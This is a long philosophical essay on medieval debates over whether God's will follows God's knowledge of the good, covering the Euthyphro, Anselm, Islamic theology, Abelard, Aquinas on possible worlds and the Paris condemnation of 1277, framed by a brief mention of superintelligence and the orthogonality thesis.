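# Medieval intellectualism and voluntarism about the divine will, and the question whether a superintelligence must want what is good

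## The question and its terms, from Plato's Euthyphro

Theologians in the universities of Latin Europe developed intellectualism and voluntarism in the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries as two ways of explaining free choice. Intellectualists explained it mainly by the intellect, the power of understanding, and held that the will follows what the intellect judges good. Voluntarists explained it mainly by the will, the power of wanting and choosing, and held that the will can depart from the intellect's judgement. Both sides applied their theories to human beings, angels and God. God was the hardest case, because God's intellect is perfect, which raises the question of whether a being who knows everything about the good must will it. A similar question now divides writers on superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Some of them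 accept Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods' approval makes things good or responds to a goodness already there. The same question underlies the medieval dispute. The scholastics, the teachers of the medieval universities, had no Latin translation of the dialogue and reached the problem in other ways, but Plato's version is still the clearest place to start.

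### The argument from carrying and being carried

Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant, and is sure that the gods approve. Socrates asks him what holiness is. (The translation in Perseus, Tufts University's online classical library, uses "holy"; other translators use "pious".) Euthyphro answers that the holy is what is dear to the gods. But the gods of Greek myth quarrel, and Socrates points out that they must quarrel about right and wrong, since anyone can settle a dispute about numbers by counting or about weights by weighing. Zeus might love the prosecution while Cronus hates it, which would make the same act both holy and unholy. So Euthyphro changes his definition of the holy to what all the gods love.

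At 10a in the standard numbering of Plato's pages, Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro does not understand, so Socrates turns to a simpler case. When someone carries a bag, the bag is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries a bag because it is a carried thing. The same goes for leading, seeing, and anything else done to a thing, where the act explains the state, not the reverse. Being loved is also such a state, so a thing is beloved because someone loves it.

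Socrates then asks why the gods love the holy, and Euthyphro agrees that they love it because it is holy. That gives two claims:

1. A thing is god-beloved because the gods love it.
2. The gods love a holy thing because it is holy.

If being holy and being god-beloved were the same, as Euthyphro's definition requires, we could swap the two terms in either claim. Claim 2 would then become that the gods love a thing because it is god-beloved, which the carrying example ruled out. Claim 1 would become that a thing is holy because the gods love it, which Euthyphro has just denied. If the gods' love explains a thing's holiness, its holiness cannot also explain their love, or each would end up explaining itself. Socrates concludes that the holy and the god-beloved are different. Euthyphro has named something that happens to holiness, namely that the gods love it, but has not said what holiness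 is.

Socrates' argument separates being holy from being god-beloved, but every holy thing could still be god-beloved, and every god-beloved thing holy. He also never argues for claim 2, which Euthyphro simply accepts when asked. A more stubborn Euthyphro could have answered that the gods' love makes things holy, and the carrying example would have fit that answer well. But he could then no longer have said what it is about holy things that leads the gods to love them.

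If claim 2 holds, the nature of holiness doesn't depend on how any god responds to it. The gods' love is then excellent evidence that a thing is holy, much as an expert's verdict is evidence that a painting is genuine. But we have to study holy things, not the gods' attitudes, to learn what holiness is.

### One God in place of many

If there is only one God, who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, Euthyphro's first definition no longer leads to contradiction, because there are no other gods to disagree. God also makes no mistakes about the good, so there can be no example of something good that God doesn't approve of, or the reverse. The only remaining dispute is whether God approves of things because they are good or they are good because God approves of them, which is how Leibniz later restated the dilemma.

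On the other hand, it is now much harder to accept that goodness comes first. Zeus can answer to a standard he did not make without seeming any lesser, but such a standard looks like a limit on a God who created everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* collects several such arguments. The argument from power is that if God cannot do wrong, and wrongness is fixed independently of God, then something other than God restricts what God can do. The argument from freedom is that God would be less free if there were requirements that existed before God willed anything and that God could not violate. The conclusion of both is theological voluntarism, the view that some or all moral truths hold because God wills or commands them.

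Another difference is that the gods in the *Euthyphro* respond to acts people have already done, while the God of the theologians decides whether to create a world at all, and which one. To describe that decision, the theologians needed an account of how knowing is related to willing.

### Intellect and will

For the scholastics, the intellect grasps what is good as well as what is true. It judges, for example, that finishing the accounts would be better than going fishing. The will is the power that wants and chooses what the intellect presents. In *Tom Pink on the Will*, a History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps podcast interview about medieval theories of action, the philosopher Tom Pink gives two reasons for treating the will as a separate power. Decisions respond to our reasoning about what to do more closely than other motives, such as fear or hunger, do. People also seem to control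 their decisions, while desires and fears come over them.

An everyday example in the interview also shows how the two schools differ. Someone considers whether to eat a piece of chocolate cake and judges that, all things considered, it would be best to. For an intellectualist, the will is the power of choosing on the basis of that judgement, and the choice follows. For a voluntarist, the person still has to will to eat it, and might not.

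Pink thinks the schools nonetheless shared a theory of action. Both held that an action aims at a goal, and that to want something is to direct one's mind at it as good or desirable. Philosophers call this second idea the guise of the good. It is weaker than intellectualism, which holds that choice follows the judgement of what is best, because it requires only that the thing wanted appear good in some way. A dieter who judges it best to leave the cake but eats it anyway still wants it because its taste seems good.

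The labels are modern and rather blunt. Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, keeps them because the difference in emphasis after Aquinas is marked enough to need a name, but warns that there were never two solid camps. Voluntarists differed a good deal among themselves, and several thinkers took positions in between. Hoffmann also notes that the medievals believed a person acts by means of intellect and will, and that talk of the will "choosing" is shorthand for this.

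Three friars matter most for what follows. Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), an Italian Dominican who taught at Paris, drew heavily on Aristotle's account of action and is the standard example of an intellectualist. John Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308), a Franciscan from Scotland who taught at Oxford and Paris, held that freedom originates in the will. William of Ockham (about 1287–1347), an English Franciscan, was also a voluntarist, though he disagreed with Scotus about much else.

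Much of what they wrote takes the form of the disputed question. In a university disputation, a master set a yes-or-no question, such as whether God can do better than he does. Participants brought arguments for each side, a junior scholar first tried to answer them, and the master later gave his own solution, called the determination. The written version usually opens with arguments for the answer the author is going to reject, so a modern reader may take a sentence there for the author's view when he believed the opposite. A short appeal to an authority on the other side comes next, then the author's solution, and finally his replies to the opening arguments one by one.

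Theologians used much the same layout when they lectured on the *Sentences*, Peter Lombard's twelfth-century collection of the Church Fathers' opinions. Hoffmann explains that by the 1240s it was the compulsory textbook, and that everyone had to lecture on it to become a master of theology. This is one reason so many medieval authors discuss the same odd cases, such as the fall of the angels.

### Three questions under two names

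"Intellectualism" and "voluntarism" do duty in at least three arguments, and writers often slide from one to another. The questions are these:

- (a) Is moral truth prior to God's will? To answer no, for some or all moral truths, is to be a theological voluntarist.
- (b) Does God's knowledge of the good settle what God wills?
- (c) Does any agent's judgement of the good settle its choice? This is the question about free choice in general, and "intellectualism" and "voluntarism" without further qualification refer to the answers to it.

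A person can consistently answer yes to either (a) or (c) and no to the other. Two theologians could differ in this way about a witness who lies under oath. The first answers yes to (a) and no to (c), because he holds that perjury is wrong in itself, whatever God wills, and that this witness saw clearly that telling the truth was best but lied anyway. The second answers no to (a) and yes to (c). He holds that perjury is wrong only because God has forbidden it, and that nobody commits it without first coming to think, at least for the moment, that lying is the better course.

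The questions are partly connected. If every agent follows its judgement of the good, then God does too, so an unqualified yes to (c) implies a yes to (b), provided that God judges one option to be best. If several options are equally good, or if there is no best option, God's judgement leaves something for the will to decide. Questions (a) and (b) are also connected, because God's knowledge of the good can guide God's will only if something is good before God wills anything. A theologian who holds that every kind of goodness depends on God's will therefore cannot also hold that God's knowledge of the good guides that will.

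Many medieval writers did not think a strong yes to (b) denied God's freedom, because they worked with two ideas of freedom. In Pink's account, one is power over alternatives, such as whether I raise my hand or lower it. The other is a state of complete rationality, which rules out many alternatives as foolish or wicked. On the second idea, a God who never would do evil is freer than a human being who might. The two ideas are in tension, and Pink thinks intellectualists started from the link between freedom and reason, and voluntarists from the link between freedom and alternatives.

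### Anselm on a God who wills to lie

Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) faced these questions more than a century before the universities made them a standard topic. His *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") asks whether God could forgive sin out of compassion alone, without compensation or punishment. Boso, the other speaker in the dialogue, thinks nothing should prevent this, because God is subject to no law and to nobody's judgement, and nothing is right except as God wills it.

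Anselm accepts Boso's description of God's liberty but says that liberty extends only to what is best or fitting. That whatever God wills is just does not mean that something improper would become just if God willed it. If God willed to lie, the right conclusion would be not that lying is right, "but rather that he is not God." A will can want to lie only if its hold on truth is already damaged, and a damaged will is not divine. "If God wills to lie" therefore means "if God's nature were such that he would will to lie", which Anselm compares to supposing that water is dry or fire is moist. One may say that if one impossible thing were so, another would be, but this implies nothing about whether lying is actually right.

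Anselm does let God's will decide what is right in matters that involve nothing unfitting. If God wills that it should rain, or that a certain man should die, then it is right that it should happen. He answers yes to (a) for lying, and comes close to answering yes to (b) wherever one course would be unfitting. He does not say what makes a course fitting, and much of the later debate is about how widely that word applies.

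### The same dispute in Islamic theology

Muslim theologians had already fought over question (a), and more openly. The Mu'tazilites, an early rationalist school, held that acts are good or bad in themselves and that human reason can recognise at least the general rules, such as the duty to avoid lying. The school of al-Ash'ari (died about 935) held that right and wrong depend on God's decision. Hourani (1960), in *Two Theories of Value in Medieval Islam*, calls these positions "objectivism" and "theistic subjectivism". He reports that al-Ash'ari and the later theologian al-Ghazali accepted even the hardest consequence of their view, that theft would have been right if God had commanded it. The Mu'tazilite 'Abd al-Jabbar (died 1025) replied with a case very like Anselm's, though it concerned what believers could trust rather than what God is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's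 *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Religion*, he argued that if God could lie, scripture might be false about what leads to salvation, and no religious teaching would be reliable. The Ash'arites answered that a God compelled by morality is not all-powerful. Their view won in most learned circles of Sunni Islam, which Hourani attributes partly to law. Many jurists feared that rulers would abuse the freedom to judge by their own sense of justice, so they wanted every ruling tied to a revealed text, and a theory that defined right as what God has decreed suited them.

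### Objections to resting morality on will

Philosophers still debate theological voluntarism, and three objections recur. Miller tests them in *Euthyphro Dilemma* on a simple version of the view, which holds that an act is obligatory solely because God commands it.

The objection from arbitrariness turns on whether God has reasons for these commands. If God has no reasons, morality is arbitrary, which also fits badly with a perfectly rational God. If God does have reasons, they seem to belong to a morality that existed before the commands and so doesn't depend on God's will.

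The "anything goes" objection is about what God might have commanded. If commands alone create obligations, then a command to torture an innocent child to death would make it obligatory to do so. The Ash'arites accepted this consequence for theft. Most present-day defenders reject it in much the way Anselm did, by arguing that God is essentially just or loving, so there is no possible situation in which God gives that order. An "if" sentence that starts from an impossibility is usually treated as true whatever comes after it, so "if God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory" is only trivially true and doesn't count against their view.

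This overlooks the fact that some sentences that start from impossibilities do seem false, and for a reason, such as "If seven were an even number, it would be divisible by three." Critics make the same complaint about the sentence on torture. Choo (2022) argues in *Conversational implicatures cannot save divine command theory from the counterpossible terrible commands objection* that the defender cannot explain this complaint away by appealing to what such sentences merely suggest in conversation. Anselm is in a better position because he never made the wrongness of lying depend on God's will, so he can say that a lie would still be wrong even on the impossible supposition.

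The last objection is that voluntarism makes the claim that God is good empty. If being good means meeting the standard God has set, then "God is good" means only that God meets God's own standard. A tyrant who consistently followed his own rules could do the same. Yet theological voluntarism is attractive only if the being whose will sets the standard is worth obeying.

In the usual reply, Robert Adams and other recent defenders of divine command theory concede that goodness, justice and love do not depend on God's commands, and claim only that obligation does. God can then be good independently of these commands, and can have good reasons for commanding one thing and forbidding another. These goods may now seem to form a standard above God, but the defenders answer that the standard is God's own nature. Adams explains some kinds of goodness as likeness to God. Cruelty to a child is incompatible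 with love, and God, being loving, counts this against it without consulting any external standard.

This is a good reply, but it does not end the argument. A critic can ask Socrates' question again about God's nature: is love good because God's nature is loving, or is God's nature good because it is loving? Miller describes another objection, that if God forbids cruelty because it is unloving, then its being unloving seems to be what makes it wrong, and the command adds nothing. One possible answer is that reasons often conflict, and a command turns them into a definite duty. That seems plausible for rules about worship or property, but much less so for torture, where the reasons hardly conflict. And if goodness does not depend on God's will, why should obligation? Adams answers that an obligation, unlike a virtue, involves one person making a demand on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia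 of Philosophy entry on theological voluntarism doubts that this is enough, because some reasons may have all the authority of a demand even though nobody has issued one.

The reply matters to the medieval question mainly because it moves the difficulty from (a) to (b). Once the standard lies in God's nature, which God knows perfectly, the question is how much is left for the divine will to decide. If nothing is left, God could not have done otherwise, and it becomes hard to say that God created the world freely. If something is left, then some of what God wills has no sufficient reason in what God knows.

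## Could God have made a better world?

Creation is the purest test of question (b), whether God's knowledge of the good determines what God wills. When a person chooses badly, the cause may be ignorance, tiredness or temptation. None of these could affect God, and before creation nothing else existed to interfere. So if God could have made a different world, God's knowledge of the good did not by itself determine the choice.

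### Abelard's argument and Lombard's reply

Peter Abelard (1079–1142), the leading logician of his day, argued in his *Theologia 'Scholarium'* that God could not have done anything differently. In *'God kan net doen wat God wel doen'* (Afrikaans for "God can only do what God does do"), Beukes (2011) calls the argument Megarian, after Greek philosophers who thought that people have a power only while they are using it. On their view, a builder at rest is unable to build. Abelard, however, started from God's goodness.

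Suppose there is something God could do but doesn't, such as making it rain today. If doing it would be good, all things considered, then God has passed over a good thing for no sufficient reason, which a perfectly good and wise being never does. If it wouldn't be good, then God can't do it, because God can't act badly. So there is nothing God could do but doesn't. Plato had come close to this in the *Timaeus*, part of which medieval readers had in Latin. Pini's *Scotus on the Possibility of a Better World* quotes a passage in which Plato holds that the best being may do only what is most beautiful.

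Abelard saw a difficulty for his view that God can do only what he does. A sinner who will be damned could surely have been saved, and only God could save him, so it seems God could have done something he never does. Abelard answered that "could have been saved" describes the sinner's nature, not a power in God, just as a voice can be audible where nobody is able to hear it.

The Cistercian abbot Bernard of Clairvaux led the attack on Abelard at a council in Sens in 1141. The bishops condemned several propositions, including the claim that God can do only what he does, and only in the way and at the time that he does it. Abelard later professed that God could do many things he never will do, but kept the premise that God can do only what is fitting.

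Lombard devotes a chapter of *The First Book of Sentences* to an "invective" against Abelard's conclusion. His main point is that "God can do only what is good and just" has two readings. It may mean that God can do only what is good and just as matters stand, or that whatever God did would be good and just if he did it. Lombard accepts only the second reading, from which Abelard's conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, a fair judge can pass only fair sentences, but several sentences might be fair in the same case.

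Abelard could still ask why God passed over the other good things. Part of an answer is in Lombard's next discussion, where he argues that God could improve on the universe. In *Ordinatio*, Duns Scotus reports him as arguing that a universe that could not be better would either lack no good, and so be God, or lack some good that it had no capacity to receive. In the second case, God could make it better by giving it that capacity. If this holds for every universe, God will pass over something better whichever one he makes.

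### Aquinas on ends and means

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, agrees with Abelard that God always acts wisely, but denies that this leaves only one thing God can do. He starts from the claim that any being that can grasp the good is inclined towards it, so any being with an intellect also has a will. A will seeks a good it lacks and rests in a good it has. In *Question 19*, Aquinas explains that nothing outside God moves God's will, because its chief object is God's own goodness, which God already has in full.

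Aquinas holds that God wills his own goodness necessarily, much as human beings can't help wanting to be happy, and wills everything else for its sake. But wanting an end requires wanting a particular means only if the end can't be reached without it. A traveller who wants to cross the sea must want a ship, but one who is going a short way doesn't have to want a horse, because he can walk. God's goodness is complete without creatures, so he doesn't have to will them. Once he has willed a world, he cannot not have willed it, because his will doesn't change. Aquinas argues that this doesn't mean God had to will that world, just as Socrates must be sitting while he sits but didn't have to sit down.

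He then asks whether God's will has a cause. A patient's wish for health causes her to want medicine. God's willing has no such sequence, because he wills the end and the means in a single act. He wills that medicine should exist for the sake of health, but willing health does not cause him to will medicine. We can therefore explain one part of creation by another, such as rain by the crops it waters, but we cannot explain the whole by something that caused God to will it.

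Aquinas still holds that wisdom guides God's will. *Aquinas and the Problem of No Best World* (Keltz 2016) quotes his reply that "it is impossible for God to will anything but what His wisdom approves." God is his own law, whereas human beings receive theirs from a higher power. In *Question Twenty-Three* of his earlier work *De veritate* ("On Truth"), Aquinas asks whether justice among created things depends simply on God's will, and answers that it depends first on God's wisdom. A will, even God's, is right because intellect directs it. To say that justice depends on will alone would imply that God's will does not follow wisdom, which Aquinas calls blasphemous. On justice, then, he answers yes to question (a), but he places the standard that comes before God's will in God's own intellect.

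Aquinas still has to show that God could wisely have made a different world. In *God's Power*, the part of the *Summa* on what God can do, he rejects two errors. The first is that things flow from God by nature, as only an olive tree comes from an olive seed. The second is Abelard's view that God's wisdom and justice confine him to the present order. Aquinas replies that a wise maker bases the plan on the purpose. A modest purpose, such as getting one cart across one stream, may determine most of the plan. But the purpose of creation is God's goodness, which so far exceeds every creature that no arrangement of creatures is the only wise one. So God could have made other things, and better ones.

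Whether God could have made this world better is a separate question. Pini explains that for Aquinas and his Franciscan contemporary Bonaventure, a world's identity depends on the kinds of things in it. If all human beings were taller, or if different individuals had been born, this would still be the same world, but an extra species would make it a different one. God can't improve what is essential to a kind without replacing that kind with another, just as four can't become larger without ceasing to be four. God has also already put the existing kinds in their best order. Aquinas compares the universe to a stringed instrument, on which overtightening one string spoils the melody.

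### Divine simplicity

Aquinas thinks God's intellect and will are one thing, though so far they have looked like two powers, with the first directing the second. He holds the doctrine of divine simplicity, on which God has no parts of any kind, including separate powers or qualities. Socrates has wisdom that he lacked as a baby, whereas God is identical with wisdom, and also with goodness, power and will. In *God's Power*, Aquinas writes that God's power differs from his knowledge and will "not in reality, but only conceptually". People need several concepts to think about God, but all of them refer to the same thing.

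If God's will is God's intellect, God can't know the better course and choose the worse. That supports a yes to (b). But the same doctrine threatens God's freedom. God necessarily knows whatever he knows, so if his will is the same thing as his knowledge, he should also necessarily will whatever he wills.

Aquinas raises this objection himself, and answers that knowledge concerns things as they are in the knower, while will concerns things as they exist in themselves. God can know everything about a species that never exists, because that knowledge depends only on what God is. But God's willing the species to exist consists in there being such animals in the world. So God knows every possible creature necessarily, without having to will any of them.

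This explains how God's willing can be contingent even though his knowing is not. It is less clear how one simple act, identical with God's unchanging essence, could have produced a different world. Thomists usually answer that God's act would have been exactly the same in itself, and only the creatures would have differed. But then nothing in God differs whether he makes this world or another, so it is very hard to say what in God accounts for his making this one.

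### Three rankings of worlds

Suppose God ranks the worlds he could make by their goodness and follows the rule "choose the best". The scores below show only the order of the worlds.

| Worlds God could make | What the rule yields | What remains for God's will |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 8, C = 5 | A | Nothing |
| A = 10, B = 10, C = 5 | A or B, but not C | The choice between A and B |
| W1 = 1, W2 = 2, W3 = 3, and so on without end | No world | The choice of any world, though every choice breaks the rule |

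In the first case, anyone who knew the ranking and that God follows the rule could predict the result. In the second, God's knowledge rules out C but doesn't settle the choice among the remaining worlds. In the third, the rule is impossible to follow. More knowledge or power would not help, since God already knows the whole series and can make any world in it. Making nothing doesn't satisfy the rule either, if even W1 is better than nothing. The same problem arises even if the scores have an upper limit. Worlds worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep getting better without ever reaching 1, so none of them is the best.

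Abelard assumes the first ranking. Aquinas assumes the third for the kinds of things God could make, and the first for the order of those things once God has chosen them. For Aquinas, therefore, the rule applies only to the order.

Later theologians found a difficulty even there. If one order is best, could God have chosen a worse one? Giles of Rome, who taught at Paris in the late thirteenth century, thought that God could have created several angels of one species, although they would then have had less than suits them. His colleague Henry of Ghent replied that God can never act unfittingly, and that any order God chose would be fitting within a different whole. On Henry's view God could not have chosen a worse order, but Pini points out that all the possible orders are then equally good. The first ranking has become the second, with many more worlds tied. Scotus later adopted a similar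 view.

Some worlds may not be comparable in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes William Mann's example of a woman who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a successful career in opera. Neither life seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make the opera career the better choice, which is absurd. If worlds are like this, "choose the best" again allows more than one choice.

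Robert Adams, the defender of divine command theory, thinks that a perfectly good God could pass over the best world even if there is one. God might make a lesser world whose inhabitants have lives worth living, would not have existed in the best world, and are as happy as they could have been in any other. God would then have wronged none of them, and would show what Adams calls grace by loving creatures who are not the most excellent possible. Adams adds that a man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong by not breeding dogs. The philosopher William Rowe accepts for the sake of argument that God would do no wrong, but replies that a creator who knowingly made a lesser world could still be less than perfectly good. This seems right, at least where nothing prevents the creator from making the best one. Adams has shown that God would wrong nobody, but Abelard's argument never depended on anyone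 being wronged.

### Why this world?

If Aquinas is right that God could wisely have made many different worlds, why did God make this one? Bonaventure thought the question irrational, because people could ask it whatever world they lived in. He also believed that God had a reason, known only to God. If that reason explains why this world was preferable to all the others, then God's knowledge determined the choice and Abelard was nearly right. But if it explains only why this world was worth making, we still don't know why God chose it over the others.

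Aquinas is more willing to accept God's will as the final explanation. When he discusses why God saves some people and not others, he compares God to a builder. The plan of a wall gives the builder a reason to put some stones at the bottom and others higher up, but which of two identical stones goes at the bottom depends only on what the builder wants.

Aquinas considers an objection, which draws on the Muslim philosopher Averroes (1126–1198), that something equally open to two results will produce neither until something else inclines it toward one, so God's choice would need a prior cause. He answers that this is true of causes that are contingent by nature, but that God's will, which is necessary in itself, determines itself with respect to things it doesn't need. If Aquinas is right, God must have this power, but his answer doesn't explain how it works. Leibniz, who wanted a sufficient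 reason for everything, later returned to the idea of a single best world.

Aquinas's answer to (b) is therefore a qualified yes. God's knowledge rules out every unwise world and supplies a good reason for the one God makes, but it does not determine which of the wise worlds that is. Aquinas, the standard example of an intellectualist, leaves that choice to God's will.

### Kretzmann and Rowe against Aquinas

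Norman Kretzmann, who wrote several studies of Aquinas's theology, thinks it follows from Aquinas's own premises that God could not choose whether to create. Aquinas took from Dionysius, a Christian writer of about the year 500, the principle that goodness spreads itself to others. In *Must God create a world?*, Rapaglia sets out the argument that if God is perfect goodness and goodness spreads by its very nature, then creation follows from what God is and not from a free choice. Richmond, in a review of Rowe's book on divine freedom, reports that Rowe agrees with Kretzmann about this. Kretzmann still allows God a free choice of what to create.

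Rapaglia replies that for Aquinas the essence of goodness is to be a perfection that is in some way desirable. On that account, goodness spreads the way a goal attracts those who pursue it, not the way fire heats whatever is nearby. Aquinas says this in *De veritate*, but in the *Summa contra Gentiles* he also says that things spread their goodness by acting, which is much closer to how fire heats. His texts therefore do not settle the matter.

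John Wippel, quoted in the Magis Center's *Is God Free to Create the World*, gives another reply: nothing can add to infinite goodness, so God achieves his end with or without creatures and is free not to create them. This shows that God doesn't need a world, but Kretzmann's argument is about generosity, and generous people give without needing to. A Thomist can answer that refusing someone a gift differs from never creating anyone to receive it, since in the second case nobody goes without. The opposite danger is Spinoza's view, mentioned in *Why Might God Create*, that God could have no reason to create anything other than himself. Aquinas needs God's goodness to be enough reason to create without making creation unavoidable.

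Rowe has a separate argument about which world God makes, and it is aimed at anyone who accepts the endless series. Keltz takes the premises from a version by the philosopher Klaas Kraay. In simpler words they are:

1. For every world God can make, there is a better one he could make instead.
2. If what a creator makes could have been better, then, other things being equal, the creator's act could have been better.
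3. If the act could have been better, the creator could have been better.
4. Nobody could be better than God.

The first three premises imply that whoever made our world could have been better. Together with the fourth, they imply that this creator is not God. Rowe grants that a creator faced with an endless series of ever better worlds is not at fault for stopping somewhere. His objection is only that a better creator seems possible, so Bonaventure's point that people have no right to complain does not answer it.

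Keltz rejects premises 2 and 3 on Aquinas's behalf. A world with more or finer creatures is better in one sense, but God's purpose is to communicate his goodness, and any perfectly ordered world with a sufficient range of creatures fulfils that purpose. All such worlds would then be equally good in the respect that matters to God, even if they form an endless series of better worlds in another. Keltz adds that Aquinas's God is probably not a moral agent in Rowe's sense, since no moral law stands above him.

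The tie is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's view that God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could represent his goodness well enough. That view suggests that more kinds would represent it better. Kretzmann's analogy, which Keltz himself quotes, also suggests this. It compares creating to representing a geometer's perfect, endless line with pencil dots. No set of dots is the best possible, but adding dots in the right places improves the picture.

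Aquinas has a better defence, which is that the series of better worlds has no end. Someone asked to name a whole number is no worse at arithmetic for naming one that others exceed, because every whole number has larger ones above it. Falling short is a defect only where it was possible not to fall short. Rowe would answer that this shows there can be no perfect creator, just as there is no largest number. The two sides disagree about whether perfection means doing as well as any being could in the circumstances, or doing something that could not be bettered. Even on the first meaning, a perfect God could not make just any world, since a creator who settled for a miserable world when good ones were just as easy to make would show poor character. But this sets only a minimum, and God could choose any world above it.

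Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, blocks Rowe's argument another way, by assuming that creatures make free choices that nothing outside them determines. How good a world turns out to be then depends partly on its creatures, so one of two equally good creators might end up with a better world than the other through luck. Aquinas can't easily use this reply, because he holds that God moves every created agent to act, including those that choose freely.

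## Must the will follow reason? The Paris condemnation of 1277

For Aquinas, God chooses among worlds that would all be wise choices, so God's will never goes against God's intellect. People seem to act against their own judgement every day, and in the 1270s scholars at Paris argued over whether they really can. On 7 March 1277 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, banned 219 propositions from the university's teaching. Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts sixteen of them that concern the will and its freedom, many of which are about how far the will depends on the intellect. These bear on question (c), whether an agent's judgement of the good settles its choice.

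Aquinas had died three years before the condemnation. Several of the banned propositions resemble parts of his account of choice, so this section begins with that account.

### How a choice comes about, according to Aquinas

Aquinas defines the will as an intellectual appetite, a kind of wanting that follows understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains why Aquinas thought this made the will free. A dog wants the particular things its senses present, such as the meat in front of it. A human intellect also grasps goodness in general, and many things are good in some way. In *Of the Manner in Which the Will Is Moved*, part of the *Summa*, Aquinas concludes that nature directs the will to the good in general but to no particular good.

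Aquinas also separates the content of an act of will from its occurrence. According to *Question 9. That which moves the will*, the intellect supplies the content by presenting an object, much as heat makes an action a case of heating. Whether the act occurs depends on the will, which moves itself and the other powers, including the intellect. He compares the will to a general who wants good order in the whole army and so gives orders to the captain of one company.

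Suppose a nurse, Marie, gets an offer of a better-paid post in another city. On Aquinas's account, her choice goes roughly as follows:

1. Marie wants to live well. She never chose this, because everyone wants happiness by nature. Choice, as Aquinas says in *Of the Will*, concerns the means and not the final end.
2. Because she wants to live well, her will sets her intellect to deliberate about the offer.
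3. Her intellect presents the post as good because of the salary, and as bad because it would take her away from her sick father.
4. She judges that, all things considered, she should accept.
5. Her will consents to this judgement and she chooses to accept. Reason then directs her to carry out the choice, and she writes the letter.

Aquinas denies that the offer compels Marie. He compares the will to sight. An eye turned towards something coloured all over has to see colour, but if the thing is only partly coloured, the eye can rest on the rest of it. Likewise, only something good from every point of view would necessarily draw the will, and even then a person could avoid thinking about it. The post is good only in some respects, so Marie can dwell on her father instead of the salary, and may then reach the opposite judgement. Aquinas therefore says that freedom belongs to the will but has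 its cause in reason, which can form different conceptions of the good.

Aquinas argues in *Of That Which Moves the Will* that how good a thing seems depends on a person's condition, so an angry man finds good what he would reject when calm. This partly explains why Marie dwells on the salary and not on her father. She may also decide what to think about. But if that decision needs deliberation too, she must first have decided to deliberate, and so on without end. Aquinas stops this regress with God, who moves the will towards the good in general and leaves people to choose particular goods by reasoning.

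That explains how willing gets started, but not why Marie's thoughts went one way rather than the other. If the way things appeared to her determined their direction, her choice followed from something she didn't control. If her will determined it, then at one point her will acted without a judgement to determine it. Interpreters of Aquinas have defended both readings, and (c) depends on which is right.

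### The articles on the will

The masters of the arts faculty taught philosophy, largely from Aristotle and his Arabic commentators, to students who might later study theology. In January 1277 Pope John XXI, who had heard rumours of heresy at Paris, told Tempier to find out who was spreading errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, Tempier may already have been preparing his list. Sixteen masters of theology, including Henry of Ghent, advised him. Giles of Rome later complained that some articles owed less to the masters' advice than to the "obstinacy of a few."

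The Latin text, *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque*, covers far more than the will. The banned claims include the eternity of the world, the view that only philosophers are wise, and the idea that a sorcerer can throw a camel into a ditch just by looking at it. Tempier excommunicated anyone who taught such things, and anyone who heard them taught and didn't report it within seven days. He named no offenders and seldom gave reasons. (The numbers below are those of the original list. Pierre Mandonnet rearranged it in the early twentieth century, so many modern books number the articles differently.)

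Article 163 is the claim that "the will necessarily pursues what is firmly held by reason" and cannot hold back from what reason dictates. Whoever framed it added that this necessity comes from the nature of the will and is not compulsion. A person who follows her own judgement does what she wants, unlike a prisoner dragged along by guards. Tempier evidently found this distinction insufficient, and he banned the article. He also banned the claims that knowledge necessitates a human will as it does an animal's appetite (159), and that the will is no longer free once a person has concluded what to do (158).

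The second half of Article 158 is the claim that the law punishes people only to correct their ignorance and to teach others. This follows naturally from the first half. If wrongdoers always do what they have concluded is best, the fault lies in their conclusion, and the remedy is to teach them better.

Tempier was more careful about the attraction of good things. He called it an error to say that the stronger of two goods moves the will more strongly (article 208), unless this referred only to what the good contributes. He also rejected the claim that the soul wills nothing unless something else moves it (article 194), if this meant that the object wanted fully explains the will's movement. So he allowed that goods attract people, and that greater goods attract them more, but he denied that the attraction determines what they choose.

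Tempier did give reasons for condemning article 130, "if reason is right, the will is right". He wrote that if it were true, people would need only knowledge to will rightly, and not grace, the help that God gives. That was the error of Pelagius, a monk of the early fifth century whom Augustine had opposed. Tempier also cited Augustine's comment on a verse of the Psalms, that the intellect flies ahead while desire follows slowly or not at all. Aquinas quotes this comment in *Whether the will is moved by the intellect?* as an objection to his own view, and replies that it shows only that the intellect doesn't move the will by necessity.

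### Was Aquinas a target?

Tempier directed his covering letter against members of the arts faculty, where Aquinas never taught. Historians usually name two arts masters, Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia, as the main targets. But when Roland Hissette searched their known works and three anonymous texts from the faculty, he could trace only 79 of the 219 propositions with any probability. He was unsure of 72 and could not place the other 68. John Wippel argues, against Hissette, that some came from Aquinas. The letter is consistent with this, because Tempier accused the arts masters of spreading errors, not of inventing them.

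Wippel's case is strong for some articles that don't concern the psychology of choice. Aquinas held that angels have no matter and that each species can therefore have only one angel, and articles 81 and 96 condemn something very close to this. The evidence on the will is mixed. Tempier's shorter list of 1270, which appears in UC Davis's *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241*, a collection of Paris censures, had already condemned the claims that human beings will and choose from necessity and that free choice is a passive power which its object moves necessarily. In *De malo* ("On Evil"), in a question he probably wrote at about that time, Aquinas also called it heresy to say that we choose from necessity, because this would abolish merit and blame. He would therefore have rejected article 163 as a general claim about choices.

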